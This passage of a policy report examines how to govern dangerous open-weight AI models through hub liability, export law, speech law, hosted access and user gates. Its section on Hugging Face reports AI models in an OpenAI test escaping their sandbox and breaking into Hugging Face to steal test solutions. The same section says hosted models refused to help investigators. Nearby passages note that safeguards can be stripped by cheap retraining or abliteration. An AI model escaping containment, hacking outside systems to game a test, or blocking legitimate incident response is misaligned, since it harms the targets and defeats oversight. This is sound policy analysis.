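Research funders may be better placed to act than hubs because they can put conditions on the publisher. The new DNA policy controls what grantees buy, and a similar condition could control what they release. An academic group that used federal money to build a high-risk biological model would have to check who downloaded it, or its university could lose funding. This would cover many of the specialised tools that worry biosecurity experts, but not commercial developers' models.

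### Making hubs liable

American copyright law protects a website from lawsuits over what its users upload only if it removes infringing material after a proper notice, so hubs already have a legal reason to respond to copyright complaints. This helps to explain how Meta could get copies of LLaMA taken down. Hugging Face's dispute procedure, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, gives the person who complained 14 business days to take legal action if the uploader objects. There is no similar timetable for people who report dangerous models. American law generally shields websites from other civil claims over users' content, although courts have barely considered how this applies to model weights.

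A law could give hubs a similar reason to act on dangerous capabilities. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that the government ban models that fail a safety assessment and enforce the ban through hubs and cloud companies. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that a ban would push the models underground, where ordinary people would find them less attractive.

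MacCarthy and Peng are both partly right. MacCarthy underestimates how easily people can get weights without a hub and run them on their own machines, as the LLaMA torrent showed. But Peng's objection applies mainly to people who would go looking for a torrent. People acting on a grudge may never search beyond the first page of a well-known site, so removing a model from that site would stop some of them. MacCarthy accepts that the main difficulty is foreign companies beyond the reach of American law, and wants an agreement with China to deal with them.

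Australia has shown that a country of about 27 million people can get a worldwide hub to ask more of its uploaders. In November 2025 its online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns. Uploaders must now take steps to reduce the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face could be fined up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't enforce this requirement. The requirement doesn't cover hacking or biology, and the change in terms doesn't guarantee that uploaders will comply.

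The strongest argument against liability is that hubs would remove too much. In 2018 Congress made websites liable for knowingly facilitating prostitution, and Craigslist closed its personal-ads section within days. A hub earns almost nothing from a typical free model, so it would delete anything doubtful if a lawsuit could cost it millions. It would probably delete security tools and obscure biological models first. A large company could afford lawyers and testers, and Hugging Face now has Nvidia's backing, but a small hub run by volunteers might have to close. Some uploaders would move to hubs in other countries. A law that restricted publication could also face a constitutional challenge.

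Legislators could limit this damage by fining hubs for ignoring a warning rather than for harm that a model later causes. A government tester such as CAISI would have to show that a model was dangerous, and the hub would then have a few days to remove it or put it behind a manual gate. The hub wouldn't have to test models itself. A named official would issue each order, and uploaders could appeal. The hard part would be deciding which files each order covered. Anyone can cheaply strip GLM-5.3's refusals, so an official who ordered the removal of the abliterated copies would have to explain why the original could stay.

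## Whether gated weights count as published

Under American export law, a publisher with a strict gate may face stricter rules than one with no gate. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations don't apply to published technology or software, so someone who posts weights for anyone to download usually has no duties under them. If a publisher vets applicants and forbids them from sharing the file, the weights may no longer count as published. Sending them to an approved researcher abroad would then be an export subject to the regulations.

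### The exclusion for published technology

The exclusion, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, covers unclassified technology or software "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The public must be able to get it, and anyone who gets it must be free to pass it on. Examples include books in public libraries, talks at open conferences and files on websites that anyone can visit.

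The present wording dates from 2016. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), one commenter called internet posting a loophole because someone could briefly post a file on an obscure site, and another warned of deliberate abuse, but the bureau kept the exclusion. It also agreed with a commenter that the definition doesn't address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner, and left such cases to other laws. So it is unclear whether a leak like LLaMA's makes the weights "published".

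The abandoned January 2025 rule on model weights used the same definition. It treated a model as closed if its weights weren't published under that definition, so it had no middle category for gated weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks "for now", because small research groups could study them and small companies could use them to build products such as translation software. The rule also let people retrain published weights without bringing them under its controls, if the extra training stayed below 25% of the original amount or 2 × 10²⁵ operations, whichever was higher.

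### Which gates would pass

No court seems to have decided how the exclusion applies to gated weights. The table gives the most likely answers, based on the exclusion's wording and on official guidance about other technology.

| How the publisher releases the weights | Do they count as published? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No gate, sharing allowed | Almost certainly | Anyone can download them and pass them on |
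| Automatic click-through, sharing allowed | Probably | Everyone who fills in the form gets them |
| Manual approval, sharing allowed | Doubtful | Depends on whom the publisher refuses |
| Any gate, sharing forbidden | Probably not | The licence restricts further dissemination |

GLM-5.3, which has no gate and an MIT licence, is an easy case.

A click-through gate is a little harder to classify. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* gives a free smartphone app as an example of publicly available software, although people usually need an account and must accept terms to download one. A form that admits everyone seems no more restrictive. But universities give their staff more cautious advice. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* describes a qualifying website as one with "no access controls", and Stony Brook University's *Publicly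 Available Information* lists "unrestricted public websites". A university export office might tell an academic group that asked about a click-through gate to remove it.

The best guide to manual approval is an older set of official answers, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*. In one answer, a scientific conference that takes applications and invites only leading researchers still counts as open, so a speaker needs no licence to present controlled technology there. The conference stops being open if the organisers forbid people to take notes. In another, a doctoral thesis counts as publicly available if it is on a library's open shelves, but not if it is hard to get.

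In 2016 guidance on open gatherings, the Bureau of Industry and Security looked for an intention that "all interested and technically qualified persons" could attend. By analogy, a publisher might be able to review applications and keep the exclusion if it admitted anyone with relevant expertise and let them share the file. A gate against misuse looks much less like making something available to the public, because it would refuse some qualified people whose purpose the publisher doubts or whose identity it can't confirm.

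A ban on sharing creates the clearest problem. The publisher could argue that its ban is just ordinary copyright, which the bureau doesn't count as a relevant restriction (a journal article is published even though readers may not reprint it). But copyright may not protect weights, in which case the ban would rest only on a contract and the publisher would lose its best argument. Publishers who follow NTI's advice to ban sharing of the riskier biological models would therefore probably put their weights outside the exclusion.

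### What the publisher risks

A publisher that loses the exclusion wouldn't need a licence for every download, because the Commerce Department isn't enforcing the one list entry written for model weights, and most unlisted technology can go to most countries without one. The publisher would still have to avoid supplying embargoed countries, companies under trade restrictions and certain military or weapons uses. A careful publisher would screen for some of these anyway, so the extra work today is fairly small.

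The larger risk is that the rules change after the publisher has built its gate. The government can send a company a letter saying that a particular item now needs a licence, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. According to Mayer Brown, one of the powers cited in that letter covers only items subject to the export regulations. Those items could include gated weights but not published ones. A publisher that feared such a letter could protect itself by letting everyone download the model, but it couldn't later reverse that decision.

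Congress or the Commerce Department could remove this incentive by creating an exception for safety gates. A publisher that checked its users to an agreed standard would have no more export obligations than one that checked nobody. The 2025 rule contained a partial model for this, which would have let exporters send closed weights without a licence to companies based in 18 allied countries and territories if they ensured that the recipients had suitable security. An exception for gates could cover vetted laboratories in more countries, though the government would probably still exclude embargoed countries.

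### Encryption behind a declaration of nationality

The US government has dealt with online gates before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a State Department licence to export it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began distributing PGP, a program for encrypting email, from its website in 1994. Visitors had to confirm that they were citizens or permanent residents and promise not to export the program, but copies soon appeared on servers abroad.

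When the Commerce Department took over most encryption controls at the end of 1996, it wrote this kind of gate into its rules. Posting encryption software online counted as an export unless the publisher took precautions against foreign downloads. The publisher could comply by checking that the requesting computer's address appeared to be in the United States or Canada, displaying a notice about export controls, and making each user acknowledge it. The rules did not require publishers to check identity documents. A VPN would defeat the address check today, and any eligible person who downloaded the file could always repost it abroad.

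The gate therefore protected publishers from prosecution much better than it kept encryption inside North America. A hub could also be tempted to settle for a gate that protected it legally but didn't restrict access well, if a law required "reasonable precautions" for dangerous models without specifying how well they had to work.

Meanwhile, Daniel Bernstein was challenging the controls themselves. As a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish its source code. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled the next year that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeals court also sided with him, by two votes to one. It held that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained publication because they gave officials too much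 discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions and did not provide for judicial review.

That ruling never became a lasting precedent because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, before those judges could decide, and Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a final answer. In a similar case brought by a law professor, Peter Junger, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but it didn't decide whether the licensing rules were lawful.

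Today people don't need a licence to post encryption source code for anyone to download, once they have emailed the government any required notice. The government explained a related change in 2011 by saying that once anybody can download software without restriction, continuing to regulate its export has no effect on policy (reproduced in Visual Compliance, 2011). The same reasoning would apply to GLM-5.3.

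A few traces of the old controls remain. A printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the export regulations, but an electronic copy of the same code may be. Activists used this distinction in 1997 to ship PGP's code to Europe on paper and scan it back in. Doing the same with a large language model would be impractical, since GLM-5.3's weights would fill 64 million pages at 5,000 numbers a page.

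Encryption is also an imperfect precedent because it mainly protects people. Looser rules made online shopping and private messages safer, and mainly hurt police and intelligence agencies that wanted to read those messages. A strong hacking model helps defenders but can also carry out attacks, so officials have more reason to keep control of it.

### Files that print a gun

In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed posted files for a 3D-printable plastic handgun. Within days the State Department ordered it to take them down, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times. Years of lawsuits followed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) records that the Commerce Department took over control of certain gun files after a court lifted an injunction.

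Commerce had by then narrowed the exclusion for published material. A file for producing a gun or its frame stays under export control even on a public website if it is ready for use in a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. A published book about gunsmithing is still excluded from control because a machine can't use it directly.

The government could write a similar exception for dangerous weights, which also go straight into a machine. Publishers could then no longer escape export law by removing their gates. But dangerous weights would be harder to define workably than gun files. The exception would also require people to get permission before publishing, and American courts are suspicious of such rules.

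### The argument over speech

One argument for treating weights as speech is that researchers publish them to share results and let others check them, much as Bernstein wanted to share Snuffle. Other scientists can study the weights to learn how a model works. A rule against publishing weights would interfere with that exchange even if officials only wanted to prevent hacking.

The opposing case is that weights are a working part of a machine. Nobody can read billions of weights to learn an author's idea, as a programmer can with source code, and no person chose each number. The 1999 Bernstein ruling was deliberately narrow and left open whether software that only machines can read counts as speech.

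Legal writers are divided or unsure about whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that it probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still regard a government restriction on open release as a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible because a single court defeat could otherwise bring down the whole scheme.

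The Supreme Court set out the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, the censor had to go to court and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. Other decisions require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse publishers just because they dislike them.

A scheme for weights could follow the same pattern. A developer would submit a model that met a published test for danger, and the agency would have, say, 30 days to approve the release or ask a judge to block it. The agency would have to give written reasons and show what the model could do, in a closed hearing if the evidence was itself dangerous. The release should wait until the judge decides, because a mistaken release can't be undone and an unnecessary delay would set the developer back only a few weeks.

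The Trump administration's approach so far has been less transparent. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, October 2026) describes the administration's unpublished AI framework as a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear which models the framework covers. Publishers therefore can't tell whether they need permission.

Even if weights are speech, the government might be able to restrict them. In 2001 a federal appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A narrow rule for models that can carry out serious attacks might survive on the same reasoning. The First Amendment limits only the government, so Hugging Face or a publisher can put up any gate without raising this question.

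### Is using a hosted model an export?

When someone downloads a model, the export is at least easy to identify, because the whole file goes to another person. The dispute over Anthropic's models concerned people who had only hosted access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) argues that calling hosted access an export would stretch the law considerably.

Export law restricts the "release" of technology to foreigners, and the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access alone isn't a release. Someone chatting with Fable 5 doesn't see its weights or source code. Mayer Brown adds that the department published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export, and companies have relied on them since. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's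 supporters doubt the department already has it.

The government could reply that a user can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet export law doesn't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

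Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. Just Security published a similar argument, that a detailed missile schematic is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. This is persuasive for a particular schematic, but it doesn't justify blocking a whole model when most of its answers have nothing to do with weapons. The letter to Anthropic also didn't identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make.

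The letter relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking skills give that concern some factual basis. But the rule applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, while the order covered foreigners everywhere. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often sent chip companies such letters about specific customers, but never one this broad.

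Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June 2026. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. The government's legal power over hosted models, which a company can switch off, is therefore doubtful. Its power over gated weights is clearer, but largely disappears once a developer publishes them.

### Where export controls can still work

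Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, and the 2025 export rule would have used this to reach foreign developers. If a company abroad trained a large closed model on chips made with American technology, the weights would have come under American export law, even if no American ever handled them. The company could have avoided this by publishing the weights.

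Limiting chips can delay a new model but doesn't restrict one that already exists. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that three years of chip controls also pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. The paper doesn't show how quickly those companies would have advanced without the controls, so it is weak evidence that the controls backfired. It does suggest that chip controls won't keep capable open models off the hubs for long.

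A government's other chance to act is before release, while the developer holds the only copies. If it knows about the model by then, it can ask for tests, delay the release or limit it to approved users. After release, it can only try to track down copies. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* opposes blanket controls because developers would have to identify every user, which would end open access without stopping domestic misuse. It favors assessing each model and restricting those that could help design biological weapons to vetted researchers. That restriction would require a manual gate, so this approach would also need the exception for safety gates.

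### Publishers beyond American law

American export law covers technology that leaves the United States or passes through it, and some foreign products made with American technology. It applies to Hugging Face, an American company, but gives officials much less power over a Chinese developer that posts its own weights on ModelScope.

The American definition of "published" closely follows those of four international export control groups, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members include Japan and most of Europe. A British or Japanese publisher that restricted who could pass on its weights might therefore lose a similar exclusion from export controls. China isn't a member of Wassenaar, but it has its own export controls.

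Beijing could do more than Washington to restrict today's best open models, because most of their developers are Chinese. Uren reported in July 2026 that the Chinese government was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover new open-weight models. It already reviews AI services before they open to the Chinese public, and Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 large models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. These reviews are not limits on downloads, though, and Chinese companies have continued to release weights.

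An export ban would go against some of Beijing's interests. Chinese open-weight models account for about 61% of the use of top models on OpenRouter, which routes requests to different models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Giving models away has won Chinese companies customers and goodwill abroad. But Uren expects Beijing to become uneasy about letting anyone have powerful hacking tools. Beijing can punish a company's managers at home, so it doesn't need to rely on a website form to restrict access.

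In early 2025, US Senator Josh Hawley proposed a law that would ban exporting AI models to China and importing Chinese ones, including open models. By August 2026, some administration officials were suggesting restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, Tech Policy Press reports. Another idea was to make companies liable for hosting the models. More than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare.

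A ban on foreign models would be an import control, so the published exclusion wouldn't prevent it. The president has emergency powers over foreign technology, but the law behind them exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. If a court decided that this exemption covered weights, those powers would be of little use and Congress would have to act. The administration also wants other countries to use American open models. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, saying the country needs to offer the best ones "for America to export". But foreign governments could copy any US restrictions on Chinese models.

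The European Union's AI Act exempts the publisher of a free and open-source model from most of the documentation required for other general-purpose models, though the publisher must still respect copyright and summarise the training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The publisher must then also assess and reduce serious risks, test the model and report incidents. By the rough formula used earlier, GLM-5.3 would need at least 5 trillion tokens of training to exceed that threshold.

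The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines accept that a model can be open-source even if its publisher verifies users for safety reasons, so long as the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. A model whose gate checked passports but admitted every nationality could therefore remain open-source in Europe while losing the published exclusion in the United States. If American law then required the publisher to refuse Iranians, the publisher might have to convince European officials that this wasn't unfair discrimination.

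## Using a hosted model instead of downloading it

Nobody can search every private computer for copied weights, so a publisher may control a dangerous model better by never releasing them. Genomic research has moved toward a similar approach. Instead of downloading a dataset, researchers log in to a system that holds it, run their analyses there and take away only the results, ideally after someone has checked them for personal data. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers, made this change in 2024 but left out the check on results, and its data was found for sale two years later.

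### From downloads to a platform

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and opened to researchers in 2012. It removed names, addresses and other direct identifiers, vetted each applicant, and let approved researchers download the data. Their institutions signed an agreement to keep the data secure, share it with nobody else and delete it when the project ended, usually after three years. Researchers on more than 4,000 projects received downloads before the policy changed, according to a report by UK Biobank's oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026).

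The online platform, which opened to all approved researchers in 2021, was built because the volunteers' complete genomes took up petabytes (millions of gigabytes) and were impractical to download. Researchers had to analyse the genomes on the platform, but they could still download nearly everything else, including diagnoses and questionnaire answers.

In mid-2024 UK Biobank ended almost all downloads. About 3,000 projects could keep their existing copies until their agreements ran out. Some researchers got exemptions, mainly because the platform lacked tools for analysing medical images.

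The old copies continued to leak. Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers accidentally uploaded participants' data with it. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes a *Guardian* investigation from March 2026 that found dozens of exposures. One file held hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. The files contained no names, and UK Biobank knows of no case in which an outsider identified a participant without that participant's help. UK Biobank (2026) said it had suspended a major American university because of one careless researcher.

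Deletion also depended on researchers keeping their promises. By June 2026, about 700 institutions with expired agreements still hadn't confirmed deleting their copies.

### The listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank's systems for spotting exposed data had missed the listings. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings, most of which offered help with analysis or freely available statistics. Three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of those advertised data on all 500,000 volunteers. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

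The platform had blocked downloads of the original data files but let researchers download files they had created themselves, because they need tables and charts for their papers. It did not check what was in those files. UK Biobank believes the people responsible altered participants' records and then exported them as if they were results. The campaign group medConfidential had noticed the apparent gap a month earlier, in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026).

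In two of the three cases, the hospitals blamed someone who had used an approved colleague's account, a postgraduate student in one case and a temporary employee in the other. UK Biobank had vetted the account holders, but not the people using their accounts. It has no independent way to confirm the hospitals' explanations.

UK Biobank traced the data with something like the hidden marks that a hub could put in model weights. Each project gets different code numbers in place of volunteers' names, so a screenshot of a few rows can reveal which project they came from. In the third case, however, the screenshot matched one project and the dataset behind the listing matched another, and by June nobody had explained why.

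The platform closed on 23 April. Checking every outgoing file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so UK Biobank is buying an automated system. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced that the platform would reopen in stages from September. At first, researchers would be unable to download any results. A small team would then check a limited number by hand, and automated checks would follow by early 2027. Institutions would have to confirm that they had deleted data from finished projects before they could return.

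The platform had not reopened by the end of September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that by 22 October an outside security firm had approved the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for permission from the government and national health data bodies. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a briefing on 16 December about the staged reopening and what researchers will be able to export from the platform.

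### What a supervised environment keeps in

UK Biobank's access rules follow the Five Safes, a British framework that calls for safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs. The British government's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published in July, focuses on the same framework, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). Before the Xianyu listings, UK Biobank checked outputs mainly by reviewing researchers' publications, which could catch a paper that revealed too much about a volunteer but not a stolen spreadsheet.

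A platform with a proper output check should prevent most accidental leaks, because researchers won't have participants' records on their own computers to upload by mistake. It should also make taking a whole table much harder. But it can't retrieve copies people downloaded before 2024 or stop someone from photographing the screen. Trained AI models are especially difficult to check, because a reviewer can't look through a file of weights for names or diagnoses. UK Biobank's committee warns that someone might be able to prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce that data.

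The host of an AI model has to keep the weights on its own servers while letting users take away the model's answers. Weights are easier to keep in than genomic data because most users never need to work with them directly. But the answers are harder to check than genomic results. A table of averages is usually harmless once it contains no individual records, while a single answer from a hacking model could be a working attack. The host has to judge what each answer could be used for, and a popular model produces far too many for people to read.

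### Why hosted access allows lighter checks

Carter calls for user checks one level lower on NTI's scale when a biological model is hosted than when it is downloaded. The least risky models would need no checks in either case.

| Risk level of the model | Check before a download | Check before hosted use |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | None | None |
| 2, low | Email and affiliation | None |
| 3, medium | Identity and scientific record | Email and affiliation |
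| 4, high | Documented project | Identity and scientific record |

Someone who approves a download has to guess what the applicant will do with the file for as long as they keep it. A host can begin with less information and watch what the user does. If an account on a general protein tool starts asking for changes to a dangerous virus, the host can refuse those requests, ask for more proof of identity, or close the account. Experts whom Carter interviewed thought that even counting requests would help reveal unusual use. The user also can't remove the model's safeguards, because the model runs on the host's computers.

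Hosting can also widen access. Many biologists don't have the hardware or programming skills to run a large model themselves, but they can use a website. EvolutionaryScale hosts its protein model ESM3 and also lets academics download a smaller version.

The lighter checks make sense only if the host monitors use. Carter says many monitoring methods are underdeveloped, and a small academic group may put a tool online and never look at the logs. If such a group hosted a level 2 tool, nobody would be checking users or monitoring what they did. Even an attentive host could miss someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and sends them from several accounts, which is easy to do when the host doesn't check identities.

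### Trusted-access programmes

AI companies have started to combine hosted access with checks on users. The public gets a model with strict safeguards, while approved users get a more capable model or one that refuses less.

Project Glasswing is the invitation-only programme through which Anthropic shares its Mythos models with organisations that defend important software. Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the first members. Requiring an invitation makes it hard for strangers to get access, but a small company unknown to Anthropic may have little chance of being invited.

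OpenAI accepts applications for less restricted access to its models. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets security professionals use the models for work that the ordinary safeguards might block. Its life-sciences programme, announced with GPT-5 in August 2025, is for vetted organisations in fields such as medicine and biodefence. OpenAI said it would examine an applicant's safety and security controls as well as the purpose of the work. Approved users would get detailed answers to biology questions, even when the information could also be used for harm, but the model would still refuse to help with weapons.

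These companies can cut off an account immediately, but they have published much more about who can join than about what they monitor or what would get a member removed. Anthropic's commitments to the US government include reporting malicious activity, so it must at least look for it. Members and outsiders can't easily tell how often it finds such activity or how many accounts it has closed.

UK Biobank's experience suggests that stolen and borrowed accounts will be a problem. A trusted account has fewer safeguards than an ordinary one, so it is more useful to a criminal. At a company with thousands of employees, many people may also be able to lend a login to a colleague. The host could require a physical security key for each user and look for sudden changes in behaviour, such as a bank's security team starting to probe hospitals.

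The vaccine funder CEPI is designing a platform with more layers of access control. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, describe stricter checks for riskier tools, legal agreements with users who need the full range of data and tools, and possibly an AI agent that monitors the whole system for signs of misuse. Technical development is only beginning, so nobody knows yet how well the agent would work. At a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, participants said that decisions about whom to trust should account for local circumstances and be made by a body that users trust.

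### Weights that researchers can study but not export

Scientists studying how a model works need to measure what happens inside it, and sometimes to change a few weights to see the effect, which they can't do by typing questions into a website. One compromise is to give them the weights inside a protected environment that blocks exports. They would run their own code there and take away only checked results, as UK Biobank's users are supposed to.

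This could work better for large models than it has for health data, because the models' files are much bigger. Suppose the environment lets out no more than 100 megabytes a day in total. A table with 100 bytes about each of UK Biobank's 500,000 volunteers takes up 50 megabytes, so a thief could get it out within a day. Getting out GLM-5.3's 640 gigabytes would take more than 17 years. Even a version compressed to 160 gigabytes would take over four years, and few people would still want it by then.

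The limit offers much less protection for small models. A biological tool with a billion weights takes up about 2 gigabytes, so a thief could copy it out in 20 days. For these tools, reviewers would have to inspect the contents of each file, and a thief could disguise weights as measurements. A strict limit would also inconvenience honest researchers, who often produce large files when they record a model's internal activity. They would have to do most of their analysis inside the environment.

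Some hosts let customers retrain a model without seeing its weights, but this can still remove the model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, through OpenAI's own service and for less than $0.20, was enough to remove its safeguards. But unlike the publisher of a downloaded model, a host can test the retrained version before anyone uses it and delete it if it fails.

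Trusted execution environments might extend this protection to computers that the publisher doesn't own. These are parts of a processor that encrypt a program's memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. A hospital could then run a model on its own server without being able to copy the weights, and without sending patient records to the publisher. But the hardware isn't secure against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025 researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from leading versions of this hardware. For now, it would be safer to use it at organisations the publisher already trusts than to ship it to strangers.

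### Privacy, cost and dependence on a host

A hospital that sends patient records to a hosted model, or a company that sends unreleased source code, has to trust the host's staff, security and government. A contract can forbid the host to keep or read the material, but the customer can't easily confirm that the host complies. Monitoring for misuse makes this worse because the host has to examine requests, some of which will contain secrets.

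Hosting also moves costs from the user to the host. UK Biobank needed £20 million from the research funder Wellcome to set up its platform. A small academic group pays almost nothing to release a biological tool as a download, but hosting it means paying for processors, maintenance and user support for years. Carter wants funders to provide cheap computing for groups that manage access properly. Without that help, many groups will probably release their tools as downloads.

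For very large models, using a hosted copy is often more practical than downloading one. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). At two bytes each, the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, many times more than an ordinary computer has. Most people who want to use such a model pay someone to run it anyway.

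Dependence on a host is harder to solve. When UK Biobank closed its platform, it stopped running analyses and shut out tens of thousands of researchers, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong. Some missed thesis deadlines or conference submissions. Projects will get six more months, but a student whose funding has ended may not be able to use the extra time. Researchers who had downloaded data with permission before 2024 could presumably keep working.

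A government can cause the same disruption, as the Trump administration did when its order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration also initially asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its safeguards. In either case, a foreign hospital running a downloaded model could have kept using it.

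Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks this dependence can make restrictions backfire. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the processors that advanced AI needs. If other countries can't download models, they have to rely on foreign companies. Gomes expects many users to turn to unofficial channels or less careful suppliers, where nobody monitors them. One piece of evidence is a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools. But staff who use a chatbot against company policy aren't much like people looking for help with a weapon, so the survey is weak evidence about dangerous models.

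Gomes accepts that more users would stay within a monitored system if it came with subsidised access. A publisher could also make its power over users less arbitrary by giving reasons when it removes someone, letting that person appeal to people outside the company, and warning users before a planned shutdown. Hosting the model in several countries would reduce the risk that one government could cut everyone off, but each new host would be another place where someone could steal the weights.

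### When hosted models refused to help Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype could hack. Both models were trained or configured to refuse less, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that protect its public service. The test computers had no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in a program for downloading software packages and used it to reach the internet. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, then broke into it to get them.

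Hugging Face saw only an AI agent moving through its systems over a weekend. The agent had uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then stolen passwords and keys to reach other machines. Hosted models refused to help the staff reconstruct the break-in from the records, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The hosted models' safeguards apparently failed to distinguish an investigator from an attacker, because both submit much the same commands.

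This is the strongest practical case for open weights. The defenders had a legitimate purpose and little time, and the hosted models were useless to them. The records also contained stolen credentials, which they had good reason not to send to another company. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said there was no reason to stop American models from doing tasks that Chinese models would do anyway.

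Hugging Face said the incident wasn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI later added the company to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. A hosted model might have helped immediately if Hugging Face had joined before the attack and the programme had relaxed the right safeguards. A provider could enrol hospitals, software companies and emergency response teams in advance, so that they don't have to prove their identity during an attack.

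That would not have solved the problem of sending stolen credentials to an outside company. To avoid that, Hugging Face needed the weights on its own computers, but it didn't need them to be available to everyone. With a manual gate, security teams could get approval for a local copy before an emergency, just as a laboratory registers before it receives a pathogen. Large companies would find this easy. Delangue objects that smaller ones need the same tools, and a company with one part-time technician is unlikely to have applied before it is attacked.

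## When a weak gate is worth having

A technician who never gets round to applying at a manual gate can still fill in an unchecked form in a minute. So can an attacker, but some attackers may not bother, or may worry about leaving a name. The case for light gates depends on four premises:

1. Some of the people who would misuse a model make little effort.
2. The gate adds enough effort, or enough fear of identification, to put them off.
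3. They have no equally good route without a gate close at hand.
4. The gate costs legitimate users little.

The first two are plausible for some misusers, and the fourth is true of most click-through gates. The third matters most, and it is usually false for popular models.

### Who a form would put off

Casual misusers give up easily, but a form only stops people who are too lazy or nervous to fill it in and yet willing to do the work of running the model. Running GLM-5.3 requires storing 640 gigabytes and renting a rack of processors, which will put off far more people than a form will. For a small model that runs on a laptop, a form adds a lot to the total effort because the download takes only a couple of clicks.

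A gate can deter people through fear as well as effort. Applicants don't know what the publisher checks, so a request for a legal name and date of birth may deter someone even if nobody reads the answers. That fear lasts only until a few forum posts explain that the gate accepts any name. The simplest gate on Hugging Face, which collects a username and email address, probably frightens hardly anyone, because opening a new email account is easy.

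### A worked example

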